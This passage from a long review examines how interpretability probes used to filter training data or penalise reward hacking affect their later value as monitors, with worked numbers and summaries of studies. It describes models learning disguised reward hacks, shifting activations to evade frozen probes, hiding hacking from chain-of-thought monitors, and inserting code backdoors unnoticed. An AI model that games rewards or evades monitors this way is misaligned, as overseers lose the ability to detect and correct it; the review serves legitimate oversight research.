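The last column gives the maximum factor by which a filter can increase the share of examples it wrongly keeps. Suppose one example in 1,000 is harmful but gets a low score from the probe. Removing 20% of the data can raise the share of such examples to at most 1.25 in 1,000. Keeping only the 5% with the lowest scores could raise it to 20 in 1,000. However, even a filter that removes little data can eliminate a rare kind of example completely.

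The bits from successive rounds add up because the fractions of data they keep are multiplied together. Five rounds that each remove 20% leave about a third of the data, a shift of 1.6 bits. Ten rounds that each keep the better-scoring half amount to 10 bits, enough to make a kind of example 1,024 times as common. Later rounds add pressure only if the threshold becomes stricter or new data arrives, because examples that have passed a filter will pass it again. Choosing the best of ten finished models applies at most 3.3 bits of selection to the models, not to the data.

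This measure describes how much the data changes and does not limit how much training on it can change the model. Goodfire cut a harmful habit by more than half with a shift of 0.12 bits, while Blank and colleagues' unsuccessful filter for sycophancy reached 0.38 bits. The measure also does not depend on why examples are removed. Deleting a random 20% of them also scores 0.32 bits, although it does not optimise against any probe. The figure is best read as an upper limit on how far a filter can shift the data towards low scores.

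### Data that the model writes itself

*Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) notes that when the dataset is fixed, the distribution of the training data does not depend on the current model. In reinforcement learning it does, because each round's data comes from the previous round's model. The same is true of some supervised methods, such as STaR and ReST, which have a model write solutions, keep the good ones, fine-tune on them and repeat. *Agent Q* (2024) observes that in such methods only the number of training rounds limits how far the model drifts from its starting point.

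A filter's misses behave very differently in this setting. Suppose a model writes programs, and the developer keeps those that pass some tests and that a probe does not flag, then trains the model to reproduce what is left. Honest attempts pass the tests 20% of the time and hacks always pass. The probe flags every open hack but no disguised ones. At the start, 1% of the programs are open hacks and 0.1% are disguised. If the model learns to match the kept programs exactly, and honest attempts never get any better, its output changes as follows:

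| After round | Honest attempts | Open hacks | Disguised hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 99.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 97.5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 88.8% | 0% | 11.2% |
| 4 | 61.3% | 0% | 38.7% |
| 5 | 24.0% | 0% | 76.0% |

Disguised hacks pass five times as often as honest attempts, so they gain on them by a factor of five each round. Over the five rounds they become 760 times as common (9.6 bits). Almost all of that selection pressure comes from the tests, which make hacking advantageous in the first place. The probe removes programs only in the first round, when it discards about 5% of those that passed the tests (0.07 bits), but it determines which kind of hack survives.

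The probe catches ten of every eleven hacks at the start, but it delays their spread by only about a round and a half. If the same programs had been a fixed dataset, the developer would have filtered them once, and disguised hacks would have stayed at 0.5% of the training data however many times the model trained on it.

The preference experiment by Wehner and Fritz lies between these cases. The model wrote the replies and a probe helped choose among them, but only once, so replies that the probe misjudged could not return in a later round. Wehner and Fritz still describe this as training against a probe, although no gradient passes through it. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments with a lie detector, DPO also used one round, while GRPO used many.

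### Penalising hacks or dropping them

*Steering RL Training*, a 2025 post by Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda, compares two of these uses. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests would check the solution, and the model could pass by defining its own version of that function, a form of reward hacking. The model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of answers before training, and hacked in 79% after 200 steps without any safeguard.

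A response that passed the tests earned 3.5 points, and one that failed usually earned 0.5 for its format. The researchers added a monitor and either took 3 points from each response it flagged or dropped that response from the update. They ran each version three times. One monitor was a linear probe trained on hacks and ordinary solutions to other problems. It had an AUC of 0.99 before training but classified only about 80% of responses correctly in the runs that used it as a penalty.

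The model learned to hack in none of the three runs that used the probe as a penalty, and in one of the three that dropped the responses the probe flagged. With a language model as the monitor, dropping flagged responses failed to prevent hacking in two of three runs. Across all the monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four runs with dropping and one with a penalty. Dropping did less harm to the model's programming, which was 2.3 points better than with a penalty at equal monitor accuracy.

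The loop in the numerical example also occurred, on a larger scale, in the run where dropping responses flagged by the probe failed. The probe became less accurate and began to flag more than half of the responses. Few were left in each update, and most of those were hacks it had missed.

A penalty failed only once, with a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time. A hack therefore lost its 3 points nine times in ten and earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points on average. That was more than the 0.5 points for an honest failure, so training kept reinforcing hacking. A penalty of 4 points would have lowered the average to −0.1, but it would also have punished honest programs more severely when the monitor flagged them by mistake.

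Three runs are too few to rank these methods. Most runs ended with either almost no hacking or a hacking rate of 40–60%, and a method that fails 40% of the time would still succeed in all three runs about a fifth of the time. The post suggests that the probe did better than the more accurate simulated monitor because it detects early signs of hacking, but luck could explain the difference equally well.

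In a follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), the same researchers, Wong, Engels and Nanda, used ten runs per version and trained for twice as long. They replaced the probe with one trained to detect deception in unrelated data, which caught about half of the hacks in a test before training. When they used this probe as a penalty, the model learned to hack in most runs. The weaker probe and longer training probably explain much of the difference from the earlier result.

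The follow-up also found that dropping hacks can fail even with perfect labels, as four of the ten runs still learned to hack. The researchers' definition of a hack left out programs that replaced the tests but either also solved the problem or still failed. These programs stayed in the training data, and the model learned from them to replace the tests.

Wong and colleagues measured pressure early in training as the average size of the penalty relative to the rest of the reward. Higher pressure correlated with much less hacking (−0.65) and, more weakly, with larger shifts in the activations the probe reads. Dropping caused no such shift, though hacks the probe had misclassified from the start still spread. Under the strongest penalty, which was proportional to the probe's score and worth up to twice the reward for a correct answer, 40% of runs collapsed, with the model writing short, useless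 programs that scored low on the probe.

Easier problems also made hacking less common. Without a monitor, every run learned to hack when the model could already solve a fifth of the problems, but only 60% did when it could solve about half. This may be because, as in the numerical loop, hacks gain on honest attempts by a factor of two per round when honest attempts pass half of the time, instead of a factor of five when they pass a fifth of the time.

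### Does removing the gradient change the outcome?

Researchers disagree about whether keeping the probe out of the gradient changes the result or only delays it. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a review of this research, defends the first view with a proof by Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues that standard policy-gradient methods apply no direct pressure to disguise activations. Every response in a batch comes from the same weights, so comparing rewards can favour one text over another but cannot show how the same text would have scored with different activations. A model that escapes the probe should therefore do so mainly by writing different text, which people and other monitors can inspect.

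*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* argues that selecting data with a probe is less likely to teach a model to evade the probe than including the probe's score in the loss. If an accurate probe flags 16 of 32 responses as hacks, nearly all of the other 16 are honest, so reinforcing them mostly teaches honesty rather than evasion. When the score is in the loss, gradient descent rotates one direction in activation space, because that is much easier than dismantling a complicated behaviour.

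This argument holds for the first few updates but may not hold for the whole run. In the numerical loop, 99.5% of the programs that survived the first round were honest, but the disguised hacks still took over because they earned more reward. An accurate probe prevents this only if honest behaviour earns enough reward to compete with the hacks.

The opposing view is that reinforcement learning exists to maximise quantities that have no usable gradient, so removing the gradient may slow the search for text or activations that escape the probe, but the reward for finding them remains. Even if only one response in 10,000 is a hack that the probe misses, a run of 400 steps with 256 responses each would produce about ten such hacks, all receiving the full reward.

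A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a 2026 post by Nanda, expects the slower route to be worse. The commenter predicts that a model trained by reinforcement learning will learn to keep its thinking from triggering probes in general, whereas a gradient through one probe will probably break only that probe. One reply is that reward models are essentially linear probes on the final layer, and years of training with them do not seem to have ruined interpretability. This is only partly reassuring, because a reward model usually runs on a separate network, as Goodfire's frozen copy does.

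Experiments have not settled whether a probe penalty causes a model's activations to shift when there is no gradient through the probe. Wong and colleagues found that a model trained under such a penalty first wrote hacks that the probe misclassified. Its activations did shift despite the absence of a gradient, but only after hacking had become common. Taufeeque and colleagues saw similar shifts in models that had learned to hack without any probe in the reward, so the cause may be practice at hacking rather than pressure from the probe.

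Nanda's post offers a way to reconcile some of the conflicting results. Training tends to find the easiest way to score well, so evading the probe has to be harder than learning the honest behaviour. In experiments by Rohan Gupta and Erik Jenner, models learned to evade probes, but they were rewarded for the behaviour the probe detected, so they had no honest way to earn the reward. In *Features as Rewards*, the model could usually score well by admitting ignorance or correcting a claim, and Goodfire reports that the probe still worked as a monitor after training.

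Using a probe to filter a fixed dataset once does not reward the model for evading the probe. The remaining danger is that the model imitates bad examples the probe missed, and learns to produce text that the probe misreads for the same reason.

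## How a monitor loses its value, and how the loss is measured

A probe is useful as a monitor only if its readings rise when the model misbehaves. After a developer has used the probe to choose training data, its readings can fail to rise for several reasons. One is a shared blind spot. The filter removes the harmful examples that the probe detects, so the model learns harm only from the examples it missed, and the probe will tend to miss that kind of harm again. Another is drift, in which training changes the model's activations until the probe no longer fits them. This can happen even if nobody used a probe to select the data. A third is learned evasion, in which training reinforces behaviour because the probe doesn't detect it.

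### The harm that a filter leaves behind

Suppose 500 of 10,000 training examples are harmful. A developer filters them with a probe that catches 90% of harmful examples and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. The probe flags 450 harmful examples and 190 harmless ones. Removing these leaves 9,360 examples, including 50 harmful ones that the probe scored as safe.

If the model learns to write text like the remaining data, about one answer in 190 will be harmful. How many of those answers the probe catches depends on why it missed the 50 examples:

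| Why the probe missed the 50 examples | Harmful answers it catches later |
|---|---|
| All by chance | 90% |
| 20 by chance, 30 because it cannot recognise that kind of harm | 38% |
| All because it cannot recognise that kind of harm | 0% |

A miss by chance might come from an odd phrase that lowered one example's score but won't recur in the model's own answers. In the middle case, the probe can recognise 470 of the original 500 harmful examples and caught 450 of those 470, or 96%. Only 40% of the model's harmful answers resemble the 20 it missed by chance. The probe would catch 96% of that 40%, which is 38% of all the model's harmful answers.

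Even in the last case, the filter hardly increases undetected harm. Without the filter, 5% of the model's answers would have been harmful and the probe would have missed a tenth of those, or 0.50% of all answers. With the filter, the harmful answers it misses make up 0.53% of all answers. But the developer has lost a warning, because the probe would have raised many correct alarms on the unfiltered model, and anyone investigating them might have found the rest of the harm too. On the filtered model the alarms stop, and they would also have stopped if the filter had missed 500 harmful examples of the unrecognised kind instead of 50.

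### When the activations move

The earlier two-number probe can illustrate drift. It scores an activation (a, b) as 3a − 2b and has a threshold of 3.5. The harmful texts at (3, 1) and (5, 1) score 7 and 13, and the harmless ones at (1, 2) and (1, 4) score −1 and −5. Suppose that fine-tuning shifts every activation by (−1, 1). All the scores fall by 5, so the harmful texts now score 2 and 8, and the probe misses the first. But the order of the texts hasn't changed, so the AUC is still 1, and lowering the threshold to −2 would make the probe classify all four texts correctly again.

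Suppose instead that fine-tuning swaps the two numbers in every activation. The harmful texts then score −3 and −7 and the harmless ones 4 and 10, so the AUC falls to 0, and any threshold low enough to catch a harmful text also flags every harmless one. A new probe trained on the new activations would still separate the texts perfectly. A developer needs to check both the AUC and the share of harmful texts that the probe catches at its original threshold, because a shift can sharply lower that share without changing the AUC.

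Learned evasion can produce the same shifts in activations, or it can change what the model writes. It is more likely when a procedure uses the probe's score more directly. Researchers have deliberately trained models to evade monitors, often successfully, but they rewarded the models for evasion, which a single filter does not do.

### Telling the causes apart

Four tests help to identify the cause. The developer can run the frozen probe on the trained model, and can refit the probe on that model's activations for the same labelled texts. A third test uses a different instrument, such as a person, a text classifier or a probe trained on other labels, to look for harm that the first probe cannot detect. Finally, the developer can train a control model on data with the same number of examples removed at random, and repeat the tests on it.

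| Test | Shared blind spot | Drift | Learned evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | Misses much of the remaining harm | Misjudges texts in general | Misses the harm that training rewarded |
| Refitted probe | Still misses the harm unless the new labels cover it | Recovers | Recovers if only the activations changed |
| Different instrument | Finds the harm | Works as before if it reads only text | Finds the harm unless the evasion also fools it |
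| Control model | Frozen probe catches a larger share of the harm | Frozen probe does equally badly | Frozen probe does better |

Running the same fixed texts through the filtered model and the control shows whether their activations differ. It cannot reveal blind spots, because these concern the harmful answers that the filtered model itself writes. To find them, someone has to collect that model's answers and grade them without relying on the probe.

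A refitted probe can also score well just by detecting differences in vocabulary. In Olmo 3 7B, a direction for harmfulness separated harmful prompts from ordinary instructions with an AUC of around 0.9 even when the model's weights were still random. The two sets used different words, which a probe can detect even in an untrained network. When researchers rewrote the test prompts with other vocabulary, the AUC at early stages of training fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm. A refitted probe's high AUC on familiar data is therefore only weak evidence that the model still represents harm in a way a monitor could use on new texts.

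If a refitted probe fails, the model may now represent the concept less distinctly. Removing harmful data could conceivably contribute to this. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that models that had seen toxic text in pre-training wrote more of it at first, but that their toxicity was easier to reduce afterwards. Filtering fine-tuning data is less likely to have this effect, because the model has already learned the concept in pre-training.

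### What ordinary fine-tuning does to a probe

Without a baseline, a developer might blame the filter for damage that any fine-tuning would have done. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then tested the frozen probes after twelve kinds of model update. The probes read the last token of a prompt and covered four subjects: harmfulness, high-stakes situations, personal information, and the difference between unsafe requests and safe ones that resemble them. Using six layers and five probes for each combination gave 2,520 tests.

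| Update | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (storing the weights less precisely) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 2% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a quantized model | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

None of this training used a probe. So if a frozen probe's AUC falls by 0.05 after a developer filters data and fine-tunes with LoRA, the fall alone is not evidence that the filter affected the monitor.

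The damage to a probe depended greatly on what it was meant to detect. Across all the updates, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests of the personal information probes, 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high stakes and 8% for unsafe requests. A third of the tests involved quantization, which did almost no harm, so the share after fine-tuning alone must have been about half for harmfulness and over 80% for personal information. The personal information probes lost about as much AUC when the fine-tuning data concerned safety as when it concerned privacy, so the subject of the training data doesn't explain their fragility.

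AUC also understates the loss for a monitor, which must work with few false alarms. The harmfulness probes' median AUC fell by only 0.024 over all the updates, but the share of harmful prompts they caught at a 1% false alarm rate fell by a median of ten percentage points. In a smaller comparison, AUC fell by 0.082 for probes that read responses and by 0.030 for those that read prompts. A monitor for misbehaviour usually has to read responses, so the main results may understate how much such a monitor would lose.

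Most of the information survived, as refitted probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance in a sample of 42 tests. Duan also found a way to repair probes without new labels, which is to pass the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models, fit a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and give the mapped activations to the frozen probe. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although recovering half of the lost AUC was enough to count as a repair. The probes for harmfulness and personal information returned to about their original AUC. Mapping the activations back cannot help a probe detect what it originally missed, because it only restores the original probe.

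Longer training does more damage. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that the accuracy of probes on small models fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps of further training. A map fitted without labels again restored them. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost accuracy, so training had done more than rotate the activations. Probes for the privacy filter *NeuroFilter* (2026) lost accuracy at most layers when transferred from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B to the instruction-tuned one, although probes at several later layers still worked well.

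The stage of training at which a developer builds the probe also matters. In Olmo 3 7B, the harmfulness direction changed most between the base model and the supervised fine-tuned model, then stayed nearly the same through DPO and the final model. Average activations on harmful and harmless texts tended to shift at the same points, as one would expect if training moves the representation as a whole. A probe built after supervised fine-tuning is therefore more likely to still work after preference training than one built on the base model.

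### Training against a probe that keeps up

The strongest evidence that information can survive comes from training that puts much more pressure on a probe than filtering does. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich and Tübingen, included probe scores directly in the loss. Its harmfulness experiments used Mistral 7B Instruct, which has little safety training, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct from which the researchers had removed the ability to refuse.

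They first trained probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. At each of up to 50 steps, the model wrote new answers, and training minimised the average over their tokens of

max(0, 1 + z)

where z is the probe's score, and a positive score means harmful. A token that scores 2 adds 3 to the total, while one that scores −1 or less adds nothing. A second term penalised changes in how the model answered ordinary requests.

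Some runs kept the probe frozen. In others, the researchers trained the probe further after every step, using the same labelled texts but the model's current activations. They tried a single linear probe and also a set of 16 non-linear ones that flagged a token if any of them fired. Another language model then graded the trained models' answers to 40 harmful requests from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. The table also gives the AUC of a new linear probe that the researchers trained from scratch on each finished model:

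| Trained against | Mistral: harmfulness | Mistral: new probe's AUC | Llama: harmfulness | Llama: new probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| One frozen probe | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| One updated probe | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 16 frozen probes | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 16 updated probes | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.87 |

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero while the models kept giving harmful answers. The activations for harmful and harmless texts had moved together past the fixed threshold but remained separable, like the shift by (−1, 1) in the two-number case. This was learned evasion, since training had rewarded the shift. The updated probes turned by up to about 90 degrees as they followed the activations, so shifting the activations worked only briefly, and the model had to change what it wrote.

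The new probes' AUC fell by at most 0.03 in these runs. When the researchers discarded the probe and trained another from scratch at every step, the drop reached 0.04, and harmfulness became harder to detect at some later layers. Nanda worries in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that repeated refitting makes a model hard to probe at all, and fifty steps may be too few to test this.

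The AUC in the table comes from harmful and harmless answers in an existing dataset. It shows that the trained models still distinguish the two when they read them, which is useful for an audit. It does not show whether a probe would catch the harmful answers that these models still write. A high AUC also does not show that training worked, since it was just as high after training against frozen probes, which improved behaviour much less.

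### Recipes instead of refusals

The models that became safer explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model instead said that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. A new probe scored the recipe as a whole as harmless but still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb".

*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, apparently an earlier version of the work, describes such reinterpretations in its title as natural refusals. But in the fuller results, many answers, especially Mistral's, were broken text. When asked how to post fake customer reviews, one model introduced a strategy and then just counted upwards. Other answers appeared to comply but supplied code that could not work. The probe loss rewards text that the probe scores as harmless and includes no example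 of a good answer to a harmful request, so a recipe and a list of numbers can achieve an equally low loss.

The researchers chose checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the original model's average score on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. Because the threshold applied to the average, a single score could fall further. With the single updated probe, Llama's score for following instructions fell from 58% to 51%, while its other two scores hardly changed.

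The safety gain was also easily lost. After fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations, the Llama model that had trained against 16 updated probes went from a harmfulness of 0.09 to 0.83. The original Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its normal safety training, stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. A developer who used this method before fine-tuning on ordinary data would probably lose most of the benefit.

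Training Qwen3-14B against updated probes for deception made it more honest without garbling its text. The researchers tested it on 100 questions from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Its honesty rose from 47% to 63% with one linear probe, 70% with 16 non-linear probes and 75% with 16 linear probes, with little or no loss of capability. When a user demanded an article claiming that *Tyrannosaurus rex* was a hoax, the model wrote it before training but afterwards insisted that the animal was real.

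These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the best checkpoint using the same 100 questions. After fine-tuning, new probes detected dishonesty with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 on data like that they were trained on, compared with 0.99 before. On MASK itself, the AUC was 0.69 to 0.72 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.73 before. Fine-tuning therefore made detection only slightly worse, but detection on MASK was already weak.

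### When a probe chooses the preference pairs

Data selection puts less pressure on a probe, and Wehner and Fritz tested a case close to it. They trained Gemma-3-1B with DPO on pairs of replies that a probe or a text classifier had chosen, then checked how well probes still detected toxicity. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned the model on toxic comments, with or without a frozen probe's score in the loss.

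| Training | Toxic replies | AUC of the probes used in training | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, classifier chose the pairs | 11% | – | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| DPO, one probe chose the pairs | 14% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| DPO, ten probes chose the pairs | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Supervised, no probe in the loss | 38% | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Supervised, one probe in the loss | 35% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
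| Supervised, ten probes in the loss | 35% | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The probes that chose the DPO pairs still worked after training. Other probes worked better on the models trained with those pairs than on the model trained with the classifier's pairs, but the supervised runs showed no such advantage. Adding the probe's score to the loss slightly reduced the AUC of the probes involved, but refitted probes did about as well as they did without the score in the loss.

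Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO encourages the model to keep the features that a probe reads, because it must use them to tell the chosen replies from the rejected ones. A simpler explanation may be that the text classifier that chose the pairs in the first row also decided which replies counted as toxic in every test. Training on its choices would remove the replies it classifies most clearly as toxic and leave borderline ones, which would be harder for any probe to classify.

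Chance may also explain part of the gap, because the researchers ran each version only once. If they computed the AUC on the same 100 replies as the toxicity rate, the first row's AUC is based on only about 11 toxic replies and has a standard error of about 0.07. In that row, the refitted probe also did much worse than the held-out one, which should rarely happen because the held-out probe was not adapted to the new model.

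The probe that chose the pairs kept an AUC of 0.98, which is the most relevant result for data selection. This is evidence against severe drift or evasion after one round. It is much weaker evidence against a blind spot, because the same classifier labeled both the probes' training data and the test replies. A toxic reply that both the probe and the classifier miss counts as harmless in the test, so the AUC could stay near 1 while such replies became more common.

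### Rewards from a frozen copy

Goodfire tested monitors after a longer run of reinforcement learning in *Features as Rewards*, which used probes to reward Gemma-3-12B for correcting its false claims. The probes read only a frozen copy of the model during the 360 training steps, but afterwards the researchers also ran them on the trained model's activations. They had the model write 32 possible corrections for each suspected error and used the probes to pick the best. Gemini 2.5 Pro, grading with web search, found the chosen corrections about equally good whether the probes had read the trained model or the frozen copy.

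The test supports using the probes to rank corrections, but picking the best of 32 depends only on the order of the scores. Lowering every score by the same amount would not have changed the result, though it could have kept an alarm with a fixed threshold from going off. The comparison also comes from a single run. Gemini supplied the labels used to train the probes, so any errors the probes share with Gemini would again go unnoticed.

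Different probes initially flagged the false claims, and training did not reward the model for lowering their scores. On the trained model's activations, 85% to 88% of the claims these probes flagged were false, and they caught 56% to 61% of all false claims. Goodfire reports no matching figures for the model before training, and the earlier AUC of 0.94 came from cleaner conditions, where Gemini had already marked where each claim began and ended. The results therefore do not show whether the monitor had become worse.

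In its announcement, Goodfire concludes that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations. The experiment cannot establish this, because a change in representations alone earns no reward with a frozen copy. The result is better evidence that a frozen copy limits damage to the monitor, at least over a few hundred steps. The paper acknowledges that this might not hold with further optimisation.

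### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have filtered a fixed dataset with a probe, trained a model on the rest, and then tested the same probe as a monitor of that model. Xiao and Aranguri, like Rosser and Lee, retrained models after filtering data by activations, but they judged the filters by the models' behaviour.

The experiment would need more than a random control. In the example with 10,000 examples, removing 640 at random leaves 468 harmful ones, whereas the probe's filter leaves 50. A difference between the two resulting models might come from how much harm they learned instead of which kind. A developer who knows the true labels can add a control with the same amount of harm:

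| What the developer removes | Harmful examples left | Of those, missed by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 50 |
| The 640 that the probe flags | 50 | 50 |
| A random 640 | 468 | about 47 |
| A random 450 harmful and 190 harmless examples | 50 | about 5 |

Comparing the second row with the last isolates the blind spot. If the frozen probe catches 90% of the harmful answers from the last row's model but only 38% from the second row's, the filter has more than halved the monitor's detection rate. If the probe catches about 60% from both, drift is the likelier explanation, and resetting the threshold or refitting the probe may fix it.

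Such a test would take a lot of grading, because a filtered model rarely gives harmful answers. If one answer in 190 is harmful, finding 100 harmful answers would mean grading about 19,000, and the graders could not rely on the labels that trained the probe. Prompts that bring out the behaviour would reduce that number. Goodfire's direction for harmful compliance in OLMo 2 would be a good one to test first, since the model retrained on the filtered pairs still gives plenty of harmful answers.

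## The argument against optimising on interpretability signals

Until somebody runs that experiment, a developer deciding whether to filter data with a probe has to rely partly on reasoning. Many people in AI safety think developers should never train a model on signals read from inside it. They are usually thinking of adding a probe's output to the loss or reward, which is a much stronger use of a probe than filtering data. Some of their reasons apply to filtering more than others do.

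### Three versions of the argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the argument in a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal (MIRI's *AGI Ruin* is a later edition). He argued that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some bad thoughts that are harder to detect: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

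In March 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz proposed a rule against training on interpretability signals, which he calls "the Most Forbidden Technique". Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes him at length. A model produces an output X by some method M, and a developer can study M with a technique T. Under his rule, the developer may train on X, but never on M or T, because the developer uses T to detect misbehaviour and training on it teaches the model to defeat it.

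The usual evidence for this argument comes from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a survey of the debate, describes an experiment in which Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks while a monitor checked its chain of thought for reward hacking. The model learned to hack without making it obvious in its reasoning.

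Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI development, wants developers to hold back some test of alignment, meaning whether a model does what they intend, and not to train on anything remotely similar to it. Taken literally, Mowshowitz's rule forbids filtering data with a probe, because the probe then determines what the model learns, while Kokotajlo's allows it as long as developers keep a different kind of test out of training.

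The full argument needs four claims:

1. A model can satisfy a signal without having the property that the signal stands for.
2. Training tends to find that way of satisfying it.
3. The damage spreads from the detector used in training to other detectors.
4. The signal is worth more as a test than as a guide to training.

### The dispute over Goodfire

The argument gained a specific target in February 2026, when Goodfire announced a new research programme called intentional design. Goodfire also raised $150 million that month at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*. Tom McGrath, a co-founder, described the programme in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*.

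McGrath wants to control what a model learns from each example, instead of choosing between examples. In his example, the model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate, so training on the text teaches both. To separate the two, Goodfire takes the gradient with respect to the activations and computes its dot product with the direction of each sparse autoencoder feature. It weights each product by how active the feature is and averages over the tokens. This gives a list of what the example would teach, which here also includes encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So". A developer could then accept the arithmetic and reject the rest.

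The next day, in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, Satya Benson asked whether this was the Most Forbidden Technique. One reply was that selecting parts of the gradient would be safe only if the developer could interpret all of them correctly, because otherwise the optimisation pressure would move into the parts that nobody understands.

Nanda wrote *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* partly to answer such criticism. He pointed out that he and other safety researchers had worked on similar methods. A commenter replied that the complaint was about selling the results to companies that train the most advanced models, not about the research. McGrath said elsewhere that those companies would make poor customers. He would endorse using such techniques in their training runs only if somebody found a strong way to keep tests separate from training, though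 he would not promise never to sell to them.

Nanda also saw little immediate danger because adding probes to a large company's training system would be difficult, though another commenter thought it would take a few days. A data filter avoids this difficulty because it runs before training and requires no changes to the training code. If the argument applies to filters, this difficulty will not delay the harm.

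### The gap between a signal and a property

Neither side disputes that a model can satisfy a signal without having the property it is meant to measure. Byrnes allows for one exception, in which researchers understand a model so well that no bad thoughts could go undetected, but he thinks this is unlikely.

Nanda objects that the same gap exists for everything developers train on. Human ratings of a model's answers are also an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, yet few people would forbid training on them. He considers it an empirical question whether internal signals are worse. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, opposes training on ratings too, because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good and leaves the remaining faults harder to find. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises his alternative, which is not yet possible, as learning a model's internal language well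 enough to write a goal into it directly.

Bronson Schoen, replying to Nanda, argued that the difference lies in what a developer can still check after training. Activations produce the chain of thought, which leads to the answer, so a developer who has trained on answers can still look for trouble in the reasoning or the activations. If a developer has trained on activations and no longer sees bad behaviour, there is no earlier stage to check, and the training may only have disguised the activations.

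A filter does not narrow this gap, because it keeps the harmful examples that the probe scores as safe. But the developer can still read the examples, and so can check more than in Schoen's case.

### What training finds

The claim most open to dispute is that training will find the gap. Nanda thinks training takes the easiest way to score well, so an easy honest alternative changes the outcome. He draws on concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes unwanted directions from a model's activations during training. Such an intervention has to be extremely robust if the model can do well only by getting round it, but if the model can also do well in the intended way, the intervention only has to make the unwanted way less attractive.

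Goodfire calls this principle "not fighting backprop", after the procedure that computes gradients. McGrath admits that deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails because the model learns pirate talk another way. Nanda's reasoning implies this failure, since every target response is in pirate talk and the loss keeps rewarding it. McGrath says that other ways of altering the gradient have worked in Goodfire's experiments so far.

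Two results with chains of thought suggest that the choice of monitor can also change which route is easiest:

- In the OpenAI experiment, the monitor saw the model's reasoning but not its actions. Josh Levy, a commenter, argued that this made hiding the intention easier than solving the problem honestly.
- Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to put backdoors into code without a monitor noticing. When the monitor read only the code, the model used its reasoning to design subtler backdoors. When the monitor read the reasoning as well, the model used its reasoning to argue that the backdoor was harmless. Training against both monitors together left it unable to use its reasoning to succeed more often.

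The second result is more surprising because the training rewarded the backdoors, so the model had no honest way to score well. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* takes such findings as tentative support for training against several strong, different monitors at once. However, neither experiment used probes, and changing an activation might be easier for a model than reasoning without writing anything suspicious.

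The danger also depends on how strongly the rest of training favours the unwanted behaviour, and on whether the model could disguise it without impairing its own thinking. *Why “training against scheming” is hard* argues that little pushes a model to be harmful or reveal secrets, so training against those faults meets weak resistance. But developers constantly train models to achieve harder goals, and scheming, or secretly pursuing aims that the developers don't share, can help with almost any goal. A probe might therefore remain reliable when used to train against a rude tone but become unreliable when used to train against scheming. Kaufmann and colleagues found a similar pattern for chains of thought. Rewarding the reasoning made models harder to monitor when those rewards conflicted with the rewards for the answer. The researchers had predicted no such harm when the two were compatible.

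This claim is weakest for a filter that runs once on a fixed dataset, because such a filter does not reward the model for evading the probe. The filter can still fail if the remaining examples teach the unwanted behaviour. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, MacDiarmid and colleagues filtered the reward hacks out of one model's output and trained another model on the rest, but the second model still hacked rewards and became misaligned. Subliminal learning may be the reason. The filter failed to remove the cause, but this is not evidence that the second model learned to evade the filter.

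### Why Byrnes makes an exception for brains

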